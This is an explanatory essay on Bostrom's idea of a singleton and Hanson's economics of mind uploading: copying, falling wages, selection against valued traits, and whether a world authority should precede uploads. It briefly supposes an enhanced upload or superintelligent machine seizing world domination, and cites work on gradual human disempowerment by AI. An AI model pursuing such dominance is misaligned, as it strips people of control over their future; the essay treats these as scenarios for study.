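# Singletons and mind uploading: how far power should be concentrated before minds become digital

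## What a singleton is, and what copying minds would change

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Mind uploading, which is not yet possible, would involve scanning a human brain, modelling it in detail and running the model as software. Writers on the long-term future often discuss the two together because anyone with enough computers could copy an uploaded mind, and a population of minds that could copy themselves would grow and compete in ways that no government has yet had to manage. Some conclude that the world would need a singleton, perhaps before the copying starts. Others think that property law and ordinary government would be enough, or a limited agreement between states. Still others think that a singleton is the greater danger.

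### The definition and its six examples

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. Bostrom (2005) applied it to world politics in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note published in a philosophy journal in 2006. By his definition, a singleton's top agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government that can tax and draw borders does not meet this definition if a rival could overthrow it.

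Whether a power counts as a singleton depends on who else is within its reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or an alien civilisation close enough to interfere with it.

The examples include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would also qualify if no other entity were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Another example is what Bostrom calls a "transcending upload", a biological mind that has moved to a computer, been enhanced enough to become superintelligent, and then achieved world domination.

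Bostrom's last two examples of a singleton have no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense, so convergence alone would produce a singleton. In the second, a moral code spreads that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents follow the code and can tell followers from pretenders, outsiders do better by joining, so everyone else adopts it out of self-interest. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of the whole world.

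Each of these arrangements could solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each party has a reason not to. An arms race is the usual example. Bostrom wants one word for all these arrangements because a species that can solve such problems may develop very differently in the long run from one that cannot, whichever institution provides the ability. A world government is only one kind of singleton, and one that its member states could defy would not qualify.

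A singleton could also contain much variety. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue many conflicting goals, and says the singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives might set its aims. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. He warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large bureaucracies (rigidity, micromanagement, a tendency to expand), though some would. *Singleton*, an entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, likewise allows for diverse forms of organisation within strict limits. It adds that a singleton need not support a civilisation, and might destroy the existing one on coming to power.

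The definition is wide enough to count a shared moral code with provisions for its own enforcement as a singleton, but Bostrom's condition on that code fairly clearly excludes the present world. Most states profess some common rules and sometimes punish those who break them, yet these rules do not stop arms races, and no agency or code can reliably hold the strongest states to anything. Still, the condition has no sharp threshold, because coordination can be more or less effective. In the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, Pablo asks only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent", which leaves open how coherent it must be.

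Because the definition of a singleton is broad, a prediction that one will form is easier to satisfy than a prediction of world government. A slow convergence of values would be enough to make it true.

### What uploading is

Engineers could upload a mind without understanding how the brain is organised at the higher levels. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) imagines that researchers learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each unit changes as others act on it. They then take a particular brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the assembled model on a computer. If the models of the units are good enough, the whole should respond to inputs as the original brain would. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language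 can do without knowing how the program works.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) describes three methods. "Destructive" uploading would slice and scan a frozen brain. "Gradual" uploading would use tiny devices that learn the behaviour of individual neurons and replace them one by one. "Nondestructive" uploading would leave the original brain intact, so the person would exist alongside the upload. All three raise the questions of whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Chalmers leans towards thinking it would be conscious, since nobody knows of a principled difference between neurons and silicon that would let only neurons support experience. He is unsure enough about identity that he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive procedure.

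The economic argument about uploads doesn't depend on either answer, but it does require software that can do the work the original person did. Consciousness still matters a lot to how much one should mind the results. Hanson also assumes that uploads arrive before anyone can program human-level artificial intelligence from scratch, so that human-like labour is still worth paying for.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) uses "digital mind" to mean any mind that runs on a computer, whether it began as a human or as a program. Three properties of digital minds matter for how they should be governed.

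A human child needs nine months of gestation and about two or three decades of upbringing before it can do productive work. Sotala cites an estimate of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child in the United States to the age of 18. A copy of an upload starts with all the skills of the original and needs only access to hardware. In Hanson's account, an upload population could therefore grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for it, if someone paid for them.

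The same mind could run faster on a faster computer. Sotala points out that even a 10 per cent speed advantage gives more than an extra month of thinking every year. Hanson describes a much more extreme case, an upload with a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall that moves and thinks about 260 times faster than an ordinary human and consumes about 16 watts. At that rate, an upload would live through five years in one calendar week, and would experience 260 years while a parliament took one year to pass a law.

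However, extra hardware does not always increase speed. Much of the recent growth in computing power has come from running processors in parallel, which speeds up only the parts of a task that can be done at the same time. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a computation can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If *f* is 95 per cent, the computation can never run more than twenty times faster, however many processors it uses. Owners who reach this limit could still use the spare processors to run more copies.

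An operator could save the complete state of an upload and restart it later. The most obvious use is as a backup against accidents, but Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a more unsettling one. Human productivity varies a lot with fatigue, distraction and boredom, so an operator could save an upload at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour or so. Saved states would also preserve loyalties. An employer or a government could test one copy exhaustively, start a million more from the same state, and replace each of them before experience changed its values. All this assumes that the uploads accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related uploads with that willingness a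 "superorganism".

### How copying would push wages down

Hanson builds his argument around one upload, a contract lawyer, who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with none of these. Hanson supposes she would agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

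The copy need not start with any money. If wages are far enough above that minimum, a lender can pay for the new computer and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings and still be glad to exist. The original lawyer and the copy can then each consider the same offer. Unless someone forcibly prevents them, those who accept this reasoning will keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to the lowest income at which they would agree to another copy.

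A small minority of uploads can set the wage for everyone. Suppose contract lawyers earn 100 a day, and running a copy and repaying its loan costs 15. Most uploads insist that a copy have at least 45 left over for itself, so they stop copying when the wage falls to 60. A few would accept 5, so they keep copying until it falls to 20. Since clients have no reason to pay more for the same work, everyone in the trade now faces a wage of 20, including the large majority who would never have copied themselves at that wage. In general, the wage settles at the cost of a copy plus the smallest surplus that any upload in the market insists on, regardless of what the average upload wants.

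By "a few" Hanson means enough that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high. The wage falls all the way only when several willing families of copies compete. If only one upload were willing to work for 20, and she controlled all her copies, she would do better to limit their number and charge 59. Hanson expects some families to centralise their decisions about copying to control prices, much as software firms charge more than the cost of one further copy to recover their development costs.

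How far wages would fall toward bare subsistence depends on what uploads want. Hanson grants that few people who would make productive uploads today would work for a subsistence wage, so wages would stop falling early if values stayed fixed. But he doubts that values would stay fixed, because the uploads with the lowest demands would leave the most copies, and lenders would seek them out as the most likely to repay. The smallest *m* would therefore shrink over the generations of copying. He does not expect this to end in the greatest possible poverty, because rest that improves work enough to cover its cost would survive. Comforts that add nothing to long-run productivity would tend to disappear.

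Shulman describes the same process in terms of hardware. As long as a skilled upload can earn more than it costs to rent the computer it runs on, more copies will bid for computers, and rent will rise as wages fall until the two are equal. The running cost in the figures above would therefore rise above 15, and part of the income that workers lose would go to whoever owns the computers. In Sotala's account too, wages stop falling when a copy earns just what its hardware costs to maintain.

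This is also why the argument implies very little about who would be rich. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes attacked the scenario as a dismal and elitist utopia, and he and Hanson debated it in an email exchange published as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes asked whether a few uploads would be "raking in the big bucks" while the rest worked for subsistence. Hanson replied that his low-wage forecast was consistent with either high or low concentration of ownership.

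Hanson himself makes some of the qualifications. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, which would protect janitors for longer than programmers. A large family of identical workers might do badly in trades that reward originality, but well in contract law, where clients value a reliable standard. People learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, so a labour market takes time to absorb newcomers. These frictions would slow the fall in wages and make it uneven across trades, but they would not stop it, because lenders would have a reason to pay for copies to learn any trade where wages stayed high.

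### Why growth would not be enough

An economy full of uploads would probably grow very fast. Shulman, drawing on Hanson's later work, mentions economies that double every few weeks or less. Economic growth has kept many people comfortable over the last few centuries, but whether it would do the same for everyone in an upload economy depends on how fast the population grows.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that total wealth doubles every four weeks and that the number of uploads doubles every week. With both set to 1 at the start:

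| Week | Total wealth | Number of uploads | Wealth per upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 8 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 16 | 0.125 |

After four weeks, wealth has doubled and the number of uploads has grown sixteenfold, so wealth per head has fallen to one eighth. After *t* weeks, wealth per head is 2^(*t*/4) / 2^*t*, or 2^(−3*t*/4), of its starting level. If the first uploads began with eight times what they needed to subsist, they would reach subsistence after four weeks. From then on, their numbers could grow no faster than the wealth that supports them.

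Humans have escaped this because they reproduce slowly. Hanson notes that wealth per person has been rising for a few centuries, and that if economic growth keeps accelerating, it should soon exceed the fastest rate at which people can have babies. Copying removes that biological limit, leaving the economic and political limits of who will pay for copies and who will try to stop them.

In the exchange with Hughes, Hanson argued that uploads could keep earning much more than the cost of making one only if somebody prevented nearly all the potential copies from being made. He called such population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today", without recommending them. The controls would also have to apply nearly everywhere, because a country that forbade copying would still face competition from countries that allowed it. In 1994 Hanson observed that without a world government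 or strong multilateral agreements, a ban on uploading would only delay the transition. He added that even a world government might miss copying hidden by cryptography.

Hanson took this competition as one reason to accept uploads and, at worst, tax them. Bostrom gives the same kind of competition as a reason to favour a singleton, because a singleton could deliberately reshape the fitness function, which determines what kinds of agent multiply or decline.

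### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is the prediction that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he thought this more likely true than not. He pointed to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's international bodies, and to technologies such as reliable lie detection that would help a central power. He also said that cryptography would hinder some kinds of singleton. The hypothesis sets no date and does not mention uploads, so it would be true even if a singleton formed ten thousand years from now through the gradual convergence of values.

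Whether a singleton should form depends on what it would do and what the alternatives are. Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral. One could solve coordination problems that might otherwise go unsolved, but if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it. His forecast that a singleton will form does not settle whether one should, since people may expect one and still want to resist or delay it, or want one and think it unattainable.

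Someone can want a singleton eventually without thinking it must come before uploading. Anyone who thinks it must come first has to argue that competition among uploads would quickly do damage that a later authority could not repair, and that people could build the authority in time without the help of uploads. The second claim is not obvious, because uploads might make the authority easier to build. Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other enforcing a treaty through joint inspection teams of copied uploads from both sides. The inspectors regularly return to their saved states, so neither side need fear that its secrets will leak. If uploads can help in this way, insisting on a singleton first would mean attempting a very difficult political task without that help.

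### Degrees of concentration

Power can be concentrated to different degrees, up to a single world ruler. At the low end are ordinary states, each with its own law on copying and no authority above them. Even these states might escape the pressure to compete, without any concentration of power, if defence were much easier than attack, because a state that no rival could conquer could survive being less productive than its rivals. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, lists such a defensive advantage alongside strong multilateral coordination and world government, and argues that any one of them could in principle stop competition from determining the future.

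Treaties concentrate power a little. States agree to restrict copying, perhaps with inspections and penalties, but they keep their armies and can withdraw. A narrow world authority would go further. It would make the final decisions on a short list of matters, such as weapons of mass destruction and the copying of minds, and leave everything else to its members. Under full central rule, one agency could decide everything.

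There is no clear point on this scale at which a singleton begins. Shulman thinks that the inspection scheme, extended to enough parties, would integrate them into a global singleton, so a treaty could turn into one without anybody founding a world government. The narrow authority is harder to classify. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory, so an authority that could only inspect computers would not qualify. His nearly invisible machine does little beyond guaranteeing security, but it qualifies because it could do much more than it does. An authority strong enough to stop every state on Earth from copying minds might well be strong enough to tax those states too, and anyone who proposes a narrow authority has to explain what would keep it narrow.

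## The case for a singleton: only one authority could restrain selection among copies

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that competition among uploads and other advanced minds could gradually eliminate everything people value, and that only a singleton could then prevent it. Bostrom thinks past progress is weak evidence for what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution, having produced minds, language and rising living standards, will go on producing good things. If life died out before producing observers on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would still see a long run of success, as humans do. And even if past progress was close to inevitable, it could stop when the conditions behind it changed.

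The ability to copy minds would be such a change. Bostrom does not number his premises, but the argument has roughly this form:

1. Uploads and other advanced agents will be able to copy and alter themselves quickly, so whichever kinds multiply fastest will soon make up most of the population.
2. Consciousness, play, friendship and other things that people value for their own sake may make an agent less efficient. If they do, unrestrained competition will favour agents without them.
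3. Nobody can reliably stop such agents from appearing.
4. The only remaining remedy is to change the fitness function, so that agents with the valued traits prosper in at least part of the economy.
5. Individuals trading in a free market would probably not bring this about.
6. A state or other local power could do it at home, but at some cost to its productivity, and rivals that refused to pay the cost would overtake it.
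7. Therefore, if the valued traits are costly, only a power without rivals can preserve them in the long run.

He calls agents that keep the valued traits "eudaemonic", after a Greek word for flourishing, and contrasts them with fitness-maximisers, which give up anything that does not help them multiply.

The argument is conditional on competition running in this direction by default, and Bostrom sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that it would. He offers his scenarios to weaken confidence in progress, not to predict disaster. He gives no date by which a singleton would have to exist. He also treats which policies anyone should promote now as a separate question, partly because a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

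### Outsourced minds and endless work

In the first of his two scenarios, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and artificial intelligence meanwhile advance until engineers can isolate a single mental function, such as arithmetic or language, as a module and connect it to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard are compatible with more of the others and earn more, so standards spread. An upload can rent an arithmetic module when it has accounts to do. Later it can hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to read its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves produce less and lose ground to those that use modules.

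This could end in a rich and technically advanced society in which no one is conscious. Bostrom would accept machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered. But he worries that the most productive assemblies of modules might be no more conscious than a company. Most people value companies only for what they do for human beings, and feel no guilt when one closes.

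The scenario assumes that assemblies of modules would lack consciousness and that splitting minds into modules would be efficient. Nobody knows whether either is true. On the second point, Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module built to fit it, in which case minds of roughly human scope could remain the best design. Economists have a similar puzzle about firms, which do some work themselves because buying it from outside has its own costs. Bostrom refers to that literature but does not apply it.

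The second scenario requires less new technology. Uploads stay whole and conscious, but only those that never stop working survive. Humour, games, sex, art, friendship and parenting helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but might not help an upload at all. Bostrom imagines repetitive labour aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This resembles the low-wage economy Hanson forecasts, though his forecast includes some rest.

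Humans can indulge tastes that do not help them reproduce because few of them try to have as many descendants as possible. A man with that aim would donate constantly to sperm banks. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which selection has not yet adapted human desires to the present environment. Culture could bring about that change faster than genes. Among the Hutterites, for example, a religious sect that rejects birth control, women have nine children on average. Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in "days or less". Settling space would not relieve the pressure for long. Even if colonists spread in every direction at the speed of light, he thinks their resources would grow only polynomially, while the number of copies could grow exponentially.

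Selection sometimes preserves apparently useless behaviour. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy bird can bear, so it is a signal of health that is hard to fake. Dancing or joking may advertise human qualities in the same way, and perhaps play would survive among uploads for that reason. Bostrom is sceptical, though he cannot rule it out. Copying is one reason for doubt, because an employer who can test a saved copy for as long as he likes has little use for an indirect signal of its abilities.

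"Outcompeted" can mean two things. Eudaemonic agents might die out, or they might keep the property they already have while fitness-maximisers take everything else. Strict enforcement of property rights could prevent the extinction, but Bostrom would still regard the outcome as a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. He objects to the loss of those potential lives, not to a falling share as such. One per cent of a vast economy may be more than the whole of a small one, and he even suggests that unconscious robots that owned property might leave eudaemonic agents better off. The loss of potential lives will seem much greater to someone who thinks it very important to fill the universe with good lives than to someone whose main concern is that existing people and their descendants live well.

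### Ruling out the alternatives

The simplest remedy would be to prevent fitness-maximisers from appearing. Engineers could catch random copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change when they learn, mature, take up new ideas or add new capacities, and the results of combining modules from different minds may be hard to predict. Bostrom suggests that an upload might appoint a trusted copy of itself to reverse any change the upload would not have approved beforehand. This would protect only uploads that wanted protection, so to stop every unwelcome change, a government might have to ban experiment and enhancement altogether. Bostrom thinks the resulting "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself.

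Even perfect prevention would come too late, because the first generation of uploads would already include people who would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Some humans alive today are like this, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He would still use prevention as a supplement against clear and specific dangers, such as the deliberate construction of powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human values.

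The remaining option is to change the fitness function. Laws and institutions already influence who prospers and who has descendants, so changing it on purpose would not be a new kind of act. A government could forbid outsourcing, but it would lose the productivity gains. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole, which would leave outsourcing in use where it brings the greatest return.

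Suppose, for illustration, that an outsourced mind produces 100 a day and a whole mind 80. If there are equal numbers of each, a tax of 10 on every outsourced mind pays for a subsidy of 10 to every whole one, and both end up with 90. If there are nine outsourced minds for each whole one, a tax of 2 is enough to leave everyone with 98. Protecting a small minority therefore takes only a small tax, but a rival country in which every mind outsourced would still produce more, at 100 per head against 98.

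Why would anyone need a subsidy to live in a way that they value? People today spend money on their own enjoyment without help from the state. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough among uploads:

- Property rights may fail. Fitness-maximisers who became powerful could rob the others, whether by a coup or by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. No one yet owns most of space, so even perfect enforcement of existing rights would not cover it.
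- Values may drift. If eudaemonic agents or their copies occasionally turn into fitness-maximisers, and the reverse happens less often, the eudaemonic population will shrink without any theft.
- The survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people may all want such life to exist in the distant future, but each knows that a single contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

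These three reasons are not equally strong. The free-rider problem affects only what people want for others far in the future, and does not stop anyone from paying for their own pleasures. The risk of robbery depends on how good the law is, and so on institutions as much as on evolution. Drift looks like the hardest of the three to address with better courts, because it could happen even if every contract were honoured.

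A single country could act on all three and stop selection among individuals within its borders, but selection among countries would continue. In the example, the country that protects its whole minds produces 90 or 98 per head, while its rival produces 100. Bostrom argues that the protective country eventually declines, disappears or abandons its policy. It may abandon the policy early, once its leaders foresee this outcome. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could keep the policy despite the lower output.

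This step assumes that a less productive power cannot protect itself. If defenders have the advantage that Assadi describes, a country with a productivity of 98 could survive beside one at 100, though it would still lose the race for unclaimed territory.

### War as a costly route to the same place

Bostrom considers one way in which eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning a singleton. If property rights broke down, the war that followed would not necessarily set eudaemonic agents against fitness-maximisers. Agents of both kinds would join shifting alliances. Unlike human allies, advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently, by letting others scan their minds or by altering their own motives. Coalitions would bargain for recruits, and some eudaemonic agents would join the side that eventually won. Since members of that coalition could not change allegiance,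 the other winners could never turn on them.

However, a permanent alliance that has no remaining enemies and sets basic laws for its members is a kind of singleton. To stay stable, it would have to keep its own population from evolving into a threat to its constitution, presumably by taxing the two kinds of agent differently and banning the creation of the most dangerous types. Bostrom concludes that creating a singleton directly would be better because it would avoid the waste and danger of the war. This reasoning depends heavily on permanent commitment. If minds could prove their loyalty beyond doubt, governments might use the same technique to make unbreakable treaties, and would then need neither a war nor a common ruler.

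### What follows about timing

The claim that a singleton must come before uploading is separate from this argument. It depends on Bostrom's remark that the "long run" in which protective powers lose might be quite short where uploads can reproduce very quickly.

Suppose that one upload in a million makes copies of itself, that its line doubles every week, and that the others make no copies. Twenty doublings multiply a population by about 1.05 million, so the copiers would make up about half of all uploads after twenty weeks, or after twenty days if they doubled daily. If governments began to negotiate only after the copying had started, selection would already have changed the population they were negotiating with or on behalf of. On these figures, anyone who wants an authority to restrain copying should want it in place before the copying starts.

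The figures assume that hardware is available. The copiers could double weekly only if factories built machines at that rate or if the copiers outbid everyone else for existing ones. The earliest uploads might need very expensive computers, which would leave time between the first upload and mass copying. The outsourcing scenario would take longer still because engineers would also have to learn how to separate and recombine parts of minds, so endless work is the more urgent of the two dangers.

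The speed of copying is therefore a reason to have an authority before copies become cheap, but a much weaker reason to have one before the first upload. Bostrom's notes add little, though he remarks in them that a singleton could postpone wide settlement of space until it had the technology to keep distant colonies loyal. He does not suggest that a singleton could also postpone uploading. Presumably it could, but only if it already existed.

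### Other races, and why he expects a singleton

In his note on the singleton, Bostrom lists undesirable evolution as one of four problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Another is the arms race, which is expensive even when it does not lead to war and could cause extinction if the weapons were powerful enough. A third is extreme inequality, which could result if one state, group or individual got far ahead in a decisive technology, such as superintelligence, and used it to harm everyone else or seize most resources. The winner might well form a singleton, but Bostrom argues that one created before the breakthrough could have shared the gains more fairly.

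The fourth problem is a race to colonise space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who settle "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards further oases. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it. If a settlement launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, it leaves *G* = *N*/*A* successors on average. When *G* is above 1 at the front of the wave of colonisation, some colonists can accept slower growth to leave sooner or fly farther, and their descendants will pull ahead. The front therefore ends up moving at the highest speed that still keeps *G* at 1. At that speed, however much wealth an oasis yields, an average of only one of its seeds founds a new settlement, and the rest perish on the way.

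Bostrom takes this as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton. But Hanson applies it only where colonists differ in their values or can change them, colonies are free to act on those values, and the process has lasted long enough for selection to determine behaviour at the front. He describes these assumptions as common but not the only reasonable ones.

A need for coordination does not guarantee that it will happen. Bostrom thinks the singleton hypothesis is more likely true than not, partly because of the historical trend towards larger societies and the prospect of reliable lie detection. He also has other reasons. An agency with a large lead in artificial intelligence or in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, could use that lead to stop others from catching up. Techniques for controlling minds would help it stay in power. Public support might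 also grow as coordination problems became more obvious, or jump after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars.

Neither body came close to being a singleton, and the number of sovereign states rose after 1945 as colonial empires broke up, so the historical trend is rather weak evidence. The hypothesis gets more support from its lack of a deadline (it says only "eventually") and from Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. If the chance of one forming were 1 per cent in each century, and none ever collapsed, the probability that one had formed after *n* centuries would be 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 63 per cent after ten thousand years. This assumes that civilisation survives that long and that the chance does not fall, as it might if independent colonies spread through space. The argument also gives no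 reason to expect that a singleton would form in time for uploading, or that it would be good.

### Whether selection would have time

*Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that journeys in Hanson's model of the interstellar frontier are short, so competition has many generations to act on. It contrasts this with a model of long-range settlement, where colonists need few generations and limited resources, and competitive pressure might lead to different strategies. A single well-organised expansion could be over before selection had changed much.

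Uploads on Earth could go through many generations in a short time, but perfect copying adds no new variety, so selection could only favour some existing minds over others. It could quickly favour people who love work and want many copies, since such people exist now, but it could not produce an unconscious assembly of modules until somebody designed one. How soon the worst outcomes could arrive therefore depends less on how fast uploads are copied than on how varied the first uploads are and how fast minds are deliberately redesigned. In Hanson (2008), the behaviour of humanity's descendants in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era", and for uploads that era might begin with redesign.

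### Whether valued traits are costly

The argument depends most on the premise that selection would remove enjoyment and other things we value, which is also the premise Bostrom asserts most weakly. An upload that enjoys its work may do it better than a miserable one, so selection could favour some kinds of pleasure. Curiosity and friendship may also be useful in research or in teams. Bostrom would reply that a world of contented drudges is still badly impoverished, but such a world is much better than an uninhabited one.

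An agent could also postpone what it values. It might work as hard as any fitness-maximiser while there was unclaimed territory to win, and enjoy itself afterwards. In a race for empty stars, it might lose very little by waiting. Competition in a labour market never ends, so there the agent might have to put off its enjoyment for ever. Bostrom mentions this possibility, in which eudaemonic agents survive only by permanently suppressing their inclinations.

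The size of the eudaemonic agents' disadvantage also matters. Suppose they grow 1 per cent more slowly, so that they double 99 times while fitness-maximisers double 100 times. Their numbers relative to the fitness-maximisers would halve. But a hundred doublings multiply a population by about 10^30, and no supply of computers on Earth could support that. Growth would reach its limits long before a 1 per cent handicap made much difference. A small handicap becomes dangerous only if competition continues long after growth has ended, with efficient agents repeatedly outbidding the others for a fixed stock of hardware and owners unable to simply keep what they have. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on either a large handicap or this kind of prolonged competition.

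### Whether societies would push back

People who saw their way of life disappearing might stop the process before it went far. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this objection in detail for artificial intelligence. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and governments would have less reason to please them. Firms that insisted on close human supervision would fall behind firms that did not. In a milder version humans stay rich but lose influence, and in a harsher one they cannot afford necessities. These outcomes are close to the two senses of "outcompeted" above.

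The competition could begin before machines are fully independent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on how people use language models, suggests that workers will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If teams that leave their judgement to the AI do better than people who keep using their own, important work could drift away from human values while humans still nominally do it. Bostrom's uploads lose their faculties in much the same way, by hiring outside modules whenever that is more efficient.

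Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and coordinate because companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, so the institutions that might resist would weaken along with the workers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that speeds the process up but leave out feedback that would slow it down, as if society would only watch. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 with demands for protection against AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected technology become strong enough to redirect it before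 it arrives. Uploading could plausibly provoke such a reaction, since people would have years to become afraid of it.

Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. He notes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and he allows that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He regards the outcome as indeterminate, which is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly but little reason to expect resistance to prevent it.

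Resistance might also never begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it, so they may experience a gradual cultural change as a change in what they want. The claim is hard to test, because a lack of protest would count as evidence for it. Present hostility to AI also suggests that people do notice many such changes. The problem is more troubling for uploads, because employers would prefer to copy workers who were content with their conditions, and after enough copying few uploads would want to complain.

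If protest may weaken with time, reformers have a reason to act early. The paper *Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax" on AI and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after citizens whose labour no longer funds them. It compares such governments to oil states that live on rents and neglect their people. The comparison is loose, because some oil states spend heavily on their citizens. But the argument for acting early also applies to Bostrom's tax on outsourcing, which would be harder to introduce once outsourced minds had most of the money.

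Resistance would also vary by place. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, and he counts this against any forecast of a single global decline. In Bostrom's argument, the same variety is a danger, because powers that restrict productivity lose ground to those that don't. Local resistance would therefore answer him only if it spread to all the major powers, or if those that restrained copying could hold out against those that did not.

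## The case for competition under law

Hanson considers the same competition as Bostrom but recommends almost the opposite policy. In his 1994 essay, he accepts falling wages and changing values in return for greater total wealth. By total wealth he means the market value of everything that yields income, including land, shares and the future earnings of humans and uploads. If that sum grows, some way of dividing it would leave almost everyone better off. He thinks property and contract could divide most of it, with a tax as the fallback.

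A country could adopt this policy alone because, unlike Bostrom's protective state, it would give up no output. The difficulty is domestic and concerns the people whose labour has lost its value and the uploads who have replaced them.

### What humans would live on

In Hanson's account, most biological humans would stop earning much and would live on capital. A woman whose wealth of 100 consisted of 60 in future wages and 40 in shares and land would be left with 40 if uploads made her labour worthless. She would recover the loss once those assets were worth two and a half times as much. In an economy that doubled every month, this would take about six weeks, provided her assets grew as fast as the economy. Someone who owned nothing except the ability to work would be left with nothing, however fast the economy grew.

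The argument therefore depends on who owns what. Hanson supposes that most humans hold roughly the same mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads. Uploads would then pass part of their earnings to shareholders through loan repayments. If that part is large enough, a typical human could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". A human could also upload, refuse to be copied, and live on investments more or less for ever. Such people would leave rich descendants, but those descendants would make up a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth and population.

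Uploads that are copied many times would each become poorer. Hanson does not count this as a loss to them, since they would have preferred many poorer copies to one richer self, much as parents today prefer children to a life of leisure. But parents bear much of the expense of having children, whereas an upload's copy would carry the debt itself.

### The law it needs

The debt is defensible because the original accepts it before the copy exists. The copy starts life in debt but remembers agreeing to it, which is more consent than a child gives to being born. Lenders still need a way to collect from borrowers who can copy themselves. Hanson suggests that they could refuse any upload whose family includes a deliberate defaulter, or lend to the family as a whole. The law would have to allow such terms. Courts would also need a rule for crimes, and he thinks it would be workable, if perhaps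 not ideal, to hold every copy responsible for what any one of them does. Families could then insure themselves against crimes by their members.

Humans would need ways to spread their risks before the change came. Hanson proposes letting people exchange a share of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He sees two obstacles. Tax laws encourage people to put most of their savings into a house, and some people who could diversify would not bother and would then demand a rescue. He advises individuals to diversify now or save more.

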